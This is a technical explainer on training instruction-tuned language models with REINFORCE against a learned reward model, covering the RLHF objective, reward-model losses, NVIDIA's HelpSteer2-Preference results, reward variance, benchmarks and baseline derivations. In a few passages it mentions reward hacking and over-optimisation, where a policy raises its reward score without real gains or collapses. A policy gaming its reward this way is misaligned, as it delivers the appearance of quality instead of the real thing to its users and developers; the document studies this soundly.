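# Training instruction-tuned language models with REINFORCE and a learned reward model

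## How a language model is trained against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers collect human judgements about competing answers, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions with higher rewards. REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992, is one of the simplest algorithms for this. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a more elaborate algorithm, became standard in RLHF.

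A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text before it. Pretraining on a very large body of text makes the model good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that a pretrained model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Instruction tuning trains the model to answer instead. It uses the same loss as pretraining, which pushes up the probability of each next token in the training text, but the text consists of instructions with good answers, and the loss counts only the tokens of the answer.

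Somebody has to supply those good answers, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single correct one. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one. Instruction tuning also gives the model only examples to imitate, with no signal about which of its own answers are bad. RLHF adds that signal, but it still needs instruction tuning first, because the reward model's scores would differ little if the model seldom produced a decent answer.

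InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is the best-known early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts had no human labels because the reward model scored the answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter model with instruction tuning alone about 73% of the time, which gives some idea of how much the reward model and reinforcement learning added.

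### One training step

Training with REINFORCE uses three models. The policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from the start of training. The reward model r, also frozen, takes a prompt and a complete response and returns a single number, the score.

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used batches of 512 for summarisation and about two million prompt–response pairs over a whole run.
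2. Sample a response to each prompt from the policy, token by token, until the policy produces the token that marks the end of the text. Some variants of REINFORCE sample several responses per prompt, so as to compare them with one another.
3. Pass each prompt and response to the reward model and record the score r(x, y).
4. Run the reference policy over the same responses and record the log-probability it gives them. The reference policy generates nothing here. It reads the policy's tokens, and the sum of their log-probabilities is the log-probability of the response.
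5. Form the shaped reward, R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], where the KL coefficient β sets the price of drifting from the reference.
6. Update the policy. The gradient of log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the response likelier. REINFORCE multiplies it by the shaped reward minus a baseline (a typical reward, subtracted to reduce noise), averages over the batch, and takes a small step.

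Suppose a response scores 2.0, and the policy gives it a log-probability of −40 while the reference policy gives it −46. The response has become much more likely than it was at the start of training, by 6 nats (units of natural logarithm). With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.3 and the shaped reward is 1.7. If the baseline is 1.2, the response has an advantage of 0.5 and the update makes it more likely. A response with a shaped reward of 0.9 would have an advantage of −0.3, so the update would make it less likely even though its shaped reward is positive.

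After the update, the program discards the responses and samples new ones from the changed policy. Training on the current policy's own responses is called on-policy training. Developers can also periodically collect new human judgements of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on them. Ziegler and colleagues did this 19 times within a run. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same cycle, though most of their comparisons used responses from models with instruction tuning only.

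### The objective

Repeated many times, these steps push the policy towards a maximum of

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over training prompts and over responses that the policy samples for them. The first term makes the policy favour responses that the reward model scores highly. The second, the KL divergence, keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which those scores can be trusted.

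The average shaped reward from step 5 is exactly J, because KL divergence is by definition the average log-probability ratio between the policy and the reference policy, taken over the policy's own responses. An algorithm that raises the average shaped reward therefore also raises J.

Supervised training cannot maximise J because there is no target answer to copy. The score's gradient also cannot pass back through the text to the policy's weights, because picking a token is a discrete choice. REINFORCE avoids this problem by treating the score as a fixed number and differentiating only the log-probability of a response that the policy has already produced.

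### Tokens as actions, or the whole response as one action

Reinforcement learning textbooks describe a problem as a Markov decision process. A system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and the new state may depend partly on chance. Language models fit this scheme in two ways, and papers on RLHF switch between them, sometimes within a page.

| | Each token is an action | The whole response is an action |
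|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all tokens so far | The prompt |
| Action | The next token | The complete response |
| What happens next | The token joins the text | The episode ends |
| Reward | A KL term at every token, with the score added at the last | The shaped reward, once |
| Typical algorithm | PPO | REINFORCE |

The right-hand description is a contextual bandit. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A player pulls one lever and collects any payout, and the pull has no further consequences. "Contextual" means that the best lever depends on something the player sees first, which here is the prompt.

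Both columns describe the same process, because nothing random happens between one token and the next. In a general decision process, the probability of a whole episode is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each new state. For a robot the last kind matters, since its wheels may slip. For text, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out formally, the new state is just the old text with the chosen token appended. Every environment factor equals 1 and drops out. What remains, for a given prompt, is

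π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁ … y_T₋₁),

which is the probability of the response as a single action. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 on either description.

The two descriptions also assign each response the same total reward. In the token description, the reward for token t is −β · [log π(y_t|…) − log π_ref(y_t|…)], with the score added at the last token. RLHF normally does not discount later rewards, as other reinforcement learning often does, so the total is a plain sum. The log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the response, so the token rewards add up to the shaped reward R(x, y) from step 5. Since the distribution over responses is also the same, the two descriptions have the same objective and the same best policy.

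The choice of formulation matters when an algorithm uses predictions or rewards partway through a response. PPO trains a value network to predict the expected reward from a partial response. The bandit formulation includes neither these predictions nor rewards for individual tokens. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) replaces the single score with rewards for each token and treats this as the main difference between the two formulations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions that Chan and colleagues obtain token rewards with less compute by spreading one score over the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights.

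Standard practice mixes the two views. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up "a bandit environment" but apply a KL penalty at every token. Rafailov and colleagues see a contradiction in fitting the reward model to whole responses while PPO learns values and makes updates token by token. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, conclude that the token-level view is unnecessary when only complete responses earn a real reward. The equivalence above cannot settle that claim, which is about which algorithm learns better in practice.

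The equivalence holds within a single turn between user and model, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) restricts its account to that case. If a user replies halfway through, or the model calls a search engine and reads the results, the policy's tokens alone no longer determine the next state. Transitions between states then involve chance, and the whole conversation can't be treated as one action.

### From REINFORCE to PPO and back

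Well before RLHF, from about 2015, researchers used reinforcement learning to train translation and summarisation systems. The rewards were formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a system's output shares with a human-written reference. REINFORCE was an obvious algorithm to try, but it gained a poor reputation. Ahmadian and colleagues list seven papers from 2016 to 2022 as evidence that its gradient estimates were too noisy when there were tens of thousands of possible actions at each step.

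RLHF began outside language in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between clips of behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2 in 2019, using a reward model, a KL penalty and PPO as the optimiser. With 5,000 human comparisons, they trained a model to continue stories in a given style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020, and InstructGPT extended it to instructions of all kinds in 2022. OpenAI said that ChatGPT used the same methods with slight differences in data collection. Researchers kept PPO at each stage, and by 2023 it was the default, more because they had inherited it from earlier work than because any published comparison on large language models had shown that simpler algorithms failed.

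PPO keeps a fourth large model, the value network, in memory and has many settings to tune, so researchers looked for alternatives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Other researchers returned to REINFORCE. Li and colleagues proposed in 2023 to sample an extra response to reduce noise, and Ahmadian and colleagues argued for REINFORCE more generally the following year. They argued that REINFORCE's earlier failures came from models that started out random or weak. A pretrained, instruction-tuned model puts nearly all its probability on a handful of tokens at each step, so it rarely uses most of the actions available to it, and the noise that PPO was built to suppress is much smaller to begin with. In their experiments, REINFORCE beat PPO on both summarisation and dialogue.

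### Learned and verifiable rewards

Since then, the focus of research has moved to a different source of reward. A mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program that comes with tests, does not require a reward model, because a short script can check the final answer or run the tests. Lambert and colleagues coined the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in their work on the Tülu 3 models in late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous in 2025. In *Lecture 3*, which accompanies his textbook, Lambert describes RLVR as the same policy-gradient algorithms with a different reward source. Steps 1, 2 and 6 above stay the same, and a checker replaces the reward model in step 3.

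Most reinforcement-learning findings on language models since 2025 come from experiments with RLVR, in which a checker provides the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey since revised to include work from 2025, devotes three of its five chapters on methods to RLVR, while RLHF shares one of the other two with related methods. In his textbook, Lambert also places the main areas of innovation in RLVR and the training of reasoning models. RLHF is still used, and a single run can combine it with RLVR. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, for example, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for everything else.

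Some of those findings also hold for reward models. The policy gradient has the same formula whatever the source of the reward, so a proof that a given baseline leaves its average unchanged applies in both cases. Practical advice may not carry over. A checker typically returns 1 or 0, and when every response to a prompt passes or every one fails, comparing them gives no signal. Learned scores almost never tie exactly, so a remedy for ties may do nothing for RLHF. Within what its tests cover, a checker's verdict is also close to what the developer wants, whereas a learned score is a prediction of human opinion and can be wrong in ways that a policy will find. For this reason, practice differs most over the KL penalty. Lambert reports that developers often weaken or remove it in RLVR, and removing it saves the memory that the reference policy would occupy. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty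 crucial with a learned reward, because without it the policy's text loses coherence.

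## The reward model: how it is trained and what its scores mean

A reward model is usually a language model with one part replaced. Its training determines what its scores mean, and therefore what a policy can learn from them.

### From a language model to a scorer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token in a text. Liu, Shi and Sun give the length of this vector as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Normally a final layer turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and attach a linear head, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

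r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

Here h(x, y) is the vector at the last token of the response and w is the list of the head's weights. The head uses the last token's vector because each vector depends only on the text up to its own token, so only the last one can reflect the whole response. The head has a few thousand weights, but training also adjusts the rest of the network.

### Four losses for one pair

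The usual training data are pairs. Each consists of a prompt, a response that an annotator chose (y_c) and one that the annotator rejected (y_r). The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(Δ), with Δ = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that a person prefers the first response, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The loss is −log σ(Δ), the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. Its slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so a pair that the model already ranks confidently and correctly has little effect on the weights. If developers trained only the head, this would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' vectors, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out.

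Plain Bradley–Terry training ignores how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. Some datasets record this as a number m, for example 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The Llama 2 paper subtracts m inside the logarithm, as a margin that the gap Δ between the two responses' scores should exceed, which gives the loss −log σ(Δ − m). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies the loss by m, giving −m · log σ(Δ). This has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times.

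Regression needs no pairs. Annotators rate each response separately, and the loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the rating.

Suppose annotators rated two responses 4 and 1 for helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4, and called the first "much better", so m = 3. The table compares the losses for three pairs of scores that a reward model might give the chosen and rejected responses.

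| Loss | Scores 4 and 1 (Δ = 3) | Scores 3 and 2 (Δ = 1) | Scores 1 and 4 (Δ = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (mean of the two squared errors) | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.05 | 0.31 | 3.05 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | 6.00 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 0.15 | 0.94 | 9.15 |

In the middle column, the reward model ranks the responses correctly but scores them too close together. The regression loss is ((3 − 4)² + (2 − 1)²)/2 = 1. Plain Bradley–Terry gives −log σ(1) = 0.31, the margin version gives −log σ(1 − 3) = 2.13, and the scaled version gives 3 × 0.31 = 0.94. The margin loss is large even though the ranking is correct, and Wang and colleagues worry that it could lead the model away from correct predictions. Training on this pair alone couldn't do that, because the gradient always widens the gap in the right direction, so any harm would have to come through the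 parameters that this pair shares with others. Scaling gives most weight to strong preferences, which annotators are less likely to get wrong than slight ones.

### What the scores leave open

Imagine a second reward model that gives every response the first model's score plus a number c(x), which depends on the prompt and not on the response. On any training pair the added number cancels:

[r(x, y_c) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_r) + c(x)] = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

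All three Bradley–Terry losses depend on the scores only through this difference, so both reward models have the same loss on every dataset of pairs. Scores of 3 and 2 fit an annotator's choice as well as −14 and −15 do. A trained model's c(x) depends on its initial weights and on how it generalises, and the preference data do not correct it. The scale of the scores is less arbitrary, since doubling every score would double the differences and change the predicted probabilities.

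The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a score of −5 can't be interpreted as good or bad without the scores of other responses to that prompt. With the regression loss, the ratings also fix the level of the scores. A developer can therefore use a regression model to discard all training examples below some absolute standard, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can only pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

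The constant c(x) does not change which policy is best. It adds the average of c(x) to the objective J, and the policy cannot change that average because it does not choose the prompts. The constant does affect individual REINFORCE updates. If c(x) were −15, a single update on raw scores would make every sampled response to the prompt less likely, however good the response. One purpose of a baseline is to remove such offsets.

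### NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference reward model

Wang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, wanted to know whether ratings or comparisons make better training data. Earlier datasets contained only one or the other, for different prompts and responses, so the researchers had annotators do both on the same 10,000 or so pairs of responses. Three to five people rated both responses in each pair on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and then chose one of six preferences from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The researchers asked them to prioritize following the prompt, then correctness, then formatting and clarity.

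The annotators often disagreed, and the researchers filtered the data heavily. For each pair they kept the three most similar judgements and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three remaining judgements were more than two points apart. For example, a pair with judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 was dropped because the three most similar, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. They also dropped the pairs whose average rounded to zero, which were 22% of the total. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

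Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is weak evidence that the filtering helped, since discarding disagreements raises agreement automatically. Retraining the reward model is a better test. Leaving in the widely spread pairs lowered the final reward model's benchmark score by 1.0 point, and using all the annotations instead of the closest three lowered it by another 0.4.

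Training started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and had two stages. The first used regression on the helpfulness ratings alone, for two passes through the data. The second used the scaled Bradley–Terry loss on the preference pairs, for only one pass because further passes led to overfitting. The preference labels capture differences that the ratings miss, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

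The researchers measured the results on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, averaged over four categories, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry only: plain / margin / scaled | 91.5 / 91.5 / 92.7 |
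| Regression, then Bradley–Terry: plain / margin / scaled | 92.7 / 93.0 / 93.7 |
| Regression, then scaled, then extrapolation | 94.1 |

Extrapolation extends the change in weights from the regression model to the scaled model further in the same direction, here by a factor of 1.52. The reverse order, Bradley–Terry first and regression second, reached only 92.2. The researchers attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model's scores, which ran from about −35 to 5 at the start of regression training, while the regression labels ran from 0 to 4.

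The model ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench on 1 October 2024, scoring 94.1 to Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's 93.8. I would not read much into that lead or the smaller gaps in the table, because chance alone moves a score by roughly half a point on a test of this size. The researchers also picked the checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score from a few candidates, and apparently tuned the extrapolation factor on the same benchmark. Overlap between training and test prompts seems to have mattered little. When the researchers removed 42 training prompts that shared a seven-word sequence with RewardBench and retrained the version without extrapolation, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3.

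NVIDIA's reward model scored lowest on Chat-Hard, with 85.7 against Skywork's 91.4. The two models were within 2.2 points on the subsets that people had labelled, but NVIDIA's trailed by 11 to 19 points on those that GPT-4 had labelled. This is probably because Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements, which suggests that a benchmark score can partly measure agreement with whoever wrote the labels.

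The reward model began its second stage of training with scores between 0 and 4. The Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain scores to that range, and the finished model's scores on RewardBench responses ran from −33.50 to 2.65. Across the benchmark, a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one. NVIDIA's model card warns that scores for different prompts are not comparable. NVIDIA used the model to train a policy with REINFORCE, and a later section compares that policy with one trained with PPO.

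### Benchmarks since 2024

Reward models now score close to the maximum on the benchmark that ranked NVIDIA's model first. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6 on it for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, about a ninth of the size of NVIDIA's. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. In all but one section, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The remaining section tests for arbitrary preferences. For example, "red" and "green" are equally correct answers when a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so a good reward model should score both above any wrong answer without a large gap between them.

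Reward models score about 20 points lower on this test than on the old benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, fell from 93.8 to 75.8. When Malik and colleagues published, the highest score was 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, but that model scored only 66.3 on prompts with precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u".

The test was still in use in 2026, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), and so were reward models of the kind described here. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), a recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, trains its policy against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2. *Rufus-Air* used this existing open reward model and collected no new human labels, which makes it more important to know whether a high benchmark score is a good reason to choose a reward model.

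### Accuracy and reward variance

Benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of comparisons a reward model gets right. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that accuracy leaves out something policy training depends on, which is how far apart the scores of the policy's own likely responses are. They measure this with the reward variance,

Var[r(x, y)] = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²],

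where the policy supplies the responses y and r̄(x) is their mean score.

Suppose a policy gives one of two answers to a prompt, one good and one bad, each half of the time. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both models rank the good answer higher, so both have perfect accuracy. With the mean score as baseline, the advantages are ±0.01 for the first model and ±0.4 for the second, so the second gives a gradient 40 times as large. In general, the size of the gradient of the expected score for a prompt is at most the standard deviation of the scores times a factor that depends only on the policy. If the standard deviation is close to zero, the objective is nearly flat around the current policy, and small steps barely raise it.

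Razin and colleagues prove that a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the variance. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times as long. The bound applies to gains in the true quality of the responses as well as in the score.

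A perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy, while one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can improve it quickly if it scores one good response much higher than all the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy. For example, a reward model that scores nonsense far below sensible answers, while scoring all sensible answers about the same, could greatly improve a policy that often produces nonsense but would barely improve one that never does.

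Multiplying all the scores by ten raises a low variance a hundredfold, but it also has the effect of dividing the KL coefficient by ten, and it magnifies the reward model's errors along with its correct distinctions. Razin and colleagues normalised all their reward models before measuring variance, to keep scale out of the comparison. After normalisation, the variance depends on whether a reward model's scores vary mostly with differences that the policy actually produces or with other differences.

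Their experiments used a small policy, Pythia-2.8B. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts paired with the policy's own responses from 0% to 100%. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. They then trained the policy separately against each of the six models and against the true reward, using RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that compares several responses to the same prompt.

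| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy's true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model did better than the true reward. But with longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

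After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation for accuracy is largely due to the squeezed model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. They say that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship.

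A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training against it raised its own score the most, but without a matching gain in true quality. High variance speeds up learning even when the reward is inaccurate.

I find the central argument convincing because the link between variance and gradient is almost arithmetic. It is less clear how often low variance is the main limit on training in practice. The theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps, and two of them assume that each response's probability can be adjusted independently, which isn't true of a real language model. The policies in the experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, and the "true" quality of their responses was scored by another model.

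### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Malik and colleagues directly tested how benchmark scores relate to training results. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed language model writes N responses (here 16) and the reward model picks one. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked, which makes sense because picking the best of several responses is almost the same task as the benchmark.

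They then trained a policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own Tulu family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the Tulu family, trained on flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
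| Two from the Tulu family, trained only on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, but within the first group, scores above about 50 did not predict how well the trained policy would perform. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were the best at picking responses but among the worst for training. With one of them, which scored 72.9, the policy performed almost the same after training as before.

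Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, and say the reward model and the policy should both be trained from the same instruction-tuned model. The Llama-based reward models could have had low reward variance under the Tulu policy, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. It also used a single starting policy, and PPO rather than REINFORCE. They advise applying a top reward model's recipe to one's own model instead of downloading that reward model.

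Other work also suggests that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies. *R-Align* (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy under two reward models with similar benchmark results. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed (see the section on over-optimisation). *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark tracks the performance of trained policies more closely, at least for tailoring answers to individual users.

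### Reward models that write before they score

Both reward models in the *R-Align* experiment were generative. A generative reward model keeps its next-token layer and produces a written assessment that ends in a verdict or a rating. Unlike a reward model with a linear head, it provides reasons that a person can read.

Wang and colleagues trained generative reward models on the same data, using explanations that the annotators had written for their choices. The version that wrote full explanations scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and one that output only the name of the better response scored 90.0, both well below the two-stage scorer's 93.7. The explanations covered only about 6,600 pairs of responses and followed no fixed format, so this was not the most favorable test of the approach. In more recent results, the comparison depends on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human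 Feedback* (2026) found that linear-head models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little by 70 billion, whereas generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

The main drawback of written judgements is the computation they require. Wang and colleagues estimate that a linear head takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a written judgement can take hundreds of tokens. For a batch of 512 responses, judgements of 300 tokens each would add more than 150,000 generated tokens to every training step. A judge that compares responses in pairs needs even more, since four responses to one prompt make six pairs.

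Ratings can also be too coarse. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models often gave the same rating to several responses to the same prompt. Such ties are rare with a linear head, and they reduce the training signal, as they do with a pass-or-fail checker.

Written judgements can be made more specific with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, such as "names the three causes" or "stays under 200 words". A language model checks the response against the list. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini as the checker and trained three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, a method related to REINFORCE that compares responses within a group. Rubric rewards improved all three policies on three benchmarks. However, GPT-4.1 graded those benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect biases it shares with GPT-4.1-mini.

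## The REINFORCE gradient and its baselines

Training a policy against a reward model requires knowing how a small change in the policy's weights would change the average reward. REINFORCE estimates this from sampled responses and their rewards. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Most algorithms descended from REINFORCE differ in what they subtract from the reward, or divide it by, to reduce the noise.

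### Deriving the gradient

Take a single prompt x and write θ for the policy's weights. Suppose for the moment that the reward R(x, y) is a fixed number for each response y. The average reward is a sum over every response the policy could give, each weighted by its probability:

J = Σ_y π(y|x) · R(x, y).

Only the probabilities depend on θ. The gradient ∇, which is the list of derivatives with respect to all the weights, therefore applies to them alone:

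∇J = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) · R(x, y).

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible responses. Sampling can estimate an average over the policy's responses, but the sum is not yet an average of that kind, since it contains ∇π where an average would have π. The chain rule supplies the missing factor. The gradient of log π is ∇π/π, so ∇π = π · ∇log π, and

∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) = E[R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)].

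The right-hand side is an average over the policy's responses, so we can estimate it by sampling some responses, multiplying the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward, and taking the mean. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is ∇J. Lambert derives the same formula for a general Markov decision process.

The formula contains the reward but not its gradient, so training doesn't require access to the reward model's internals. The reward could also come from a company's web service, a test script or a panel of people.

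REINFORCE uses a single score for the whole response and gives every token the same weight, whereas the gradient of the score would show which changes to the text would raise the score. If a response contains one excellent sentence and nine dull ones, an update raises or lowers the probability of all ten together. The policy can learn to prefer the excellent sentence only from many responses, some with it and some without.

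### Why a baseline reduces noise without changing the average

In a simple example, a policy gives a good answer with probability p = σ(θ) and a bad one otherwise, where θ is a single weight and p is currently 0.5. The reward model scores the good answer −14 and the bad one −15, which are ordinary scores for a model like NVIDIA's. The average reward is −15 + p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.25. The table shows REINFORCE's estimates of this slope from a single sampled answer, with and without a baseline of −14.5.

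| Sampled answer | Slope of log π | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with a baseline of −14.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (−14) | 0.5 | −7.0 | 0.25 |
| Bad (−15) | −0.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the baseline, every sample gives the exact gradient. Without it, the estimates are right on average, but each is about 29 times too large and half have the wrong sign. It would take about 840 samples to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient.

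In a real policy the noise never disappears completely, but the average always stays the same. For any baseline b that does not depend on the sampled response,

E[b · ∇log π(y|x)] = b · Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x) = b · ∇Σ_y π(y|x) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The first step takes b outside the average, which is valid only if b is independent of y. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the proof requires nothing else. The baseline may therefore depend on the prompt, the policy's current weights, or other responses that the policy sampled separately, but not on the reward of the response it is applied to. In the extreme case where b equals that reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

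Baselines have been part of REINFORCE from the beginning. Williams's name for the algorithm stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is ∇log π.

The same identity justifies treating the reward as a constant when taking the gradient, even though the shaped reward depends on the weights through the −β · log π(y|x) in its KL penalty. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) gives the general case, in which the gradient has a second term, E[∇R]. Here that term is −β · E[∇log π(y|x)], which is zero by the identity.

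### One update in pseudocode

This version samples k responses to each prompt and compares each one with the others.

```
for each prompt x in the batch:
    sample k responses y[1] ... y[k] from the policy
    for i = 1 to k:
        logp[i] = sum of the policy's log-probabilities for the tokens of y[i]
        logq[i] = the same sum under the reference policy
        R[i]    = score(x, y[i]) - beta * (logp[i] - logq[i])
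    for i = 1 to k:
        b    = (sum of all R - R[i]) / (k - 1)
        A[i] = constant(R[i] - b)

loss = -(average of A[i] * logp[i] over all prompts and responses)
compute the gradient of the loss and take one optimiser step
```

Changing the line that sets b, or rescaling A[i], turns this into most of the other variants. The function constant(), called "detach" in PyTorch, makes the software treat the advantage as a plain number when it computes derivatives.

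That function is easy to omit by mistake. Wolfe's sample PyTorch code in *REINFORCE* detaches the baseline but not the shaped reward, which contains the policy's log-probabilities. Automatic differentiation then multiplies each ∇log π by the advantage plus an unintended β · |log π(y|x)|. In Wolfe's example, β is 0.1 and the two responses have log-probabilities of −22.9 and −20.0. Their advantages should be 0.285 and −0.285, but the gradient uses weights of 2.575 and 1.715, so the update makes both responses more likely. Averaged over many samples, the extra term rewards the policy for randomness, which the objective J does not include.

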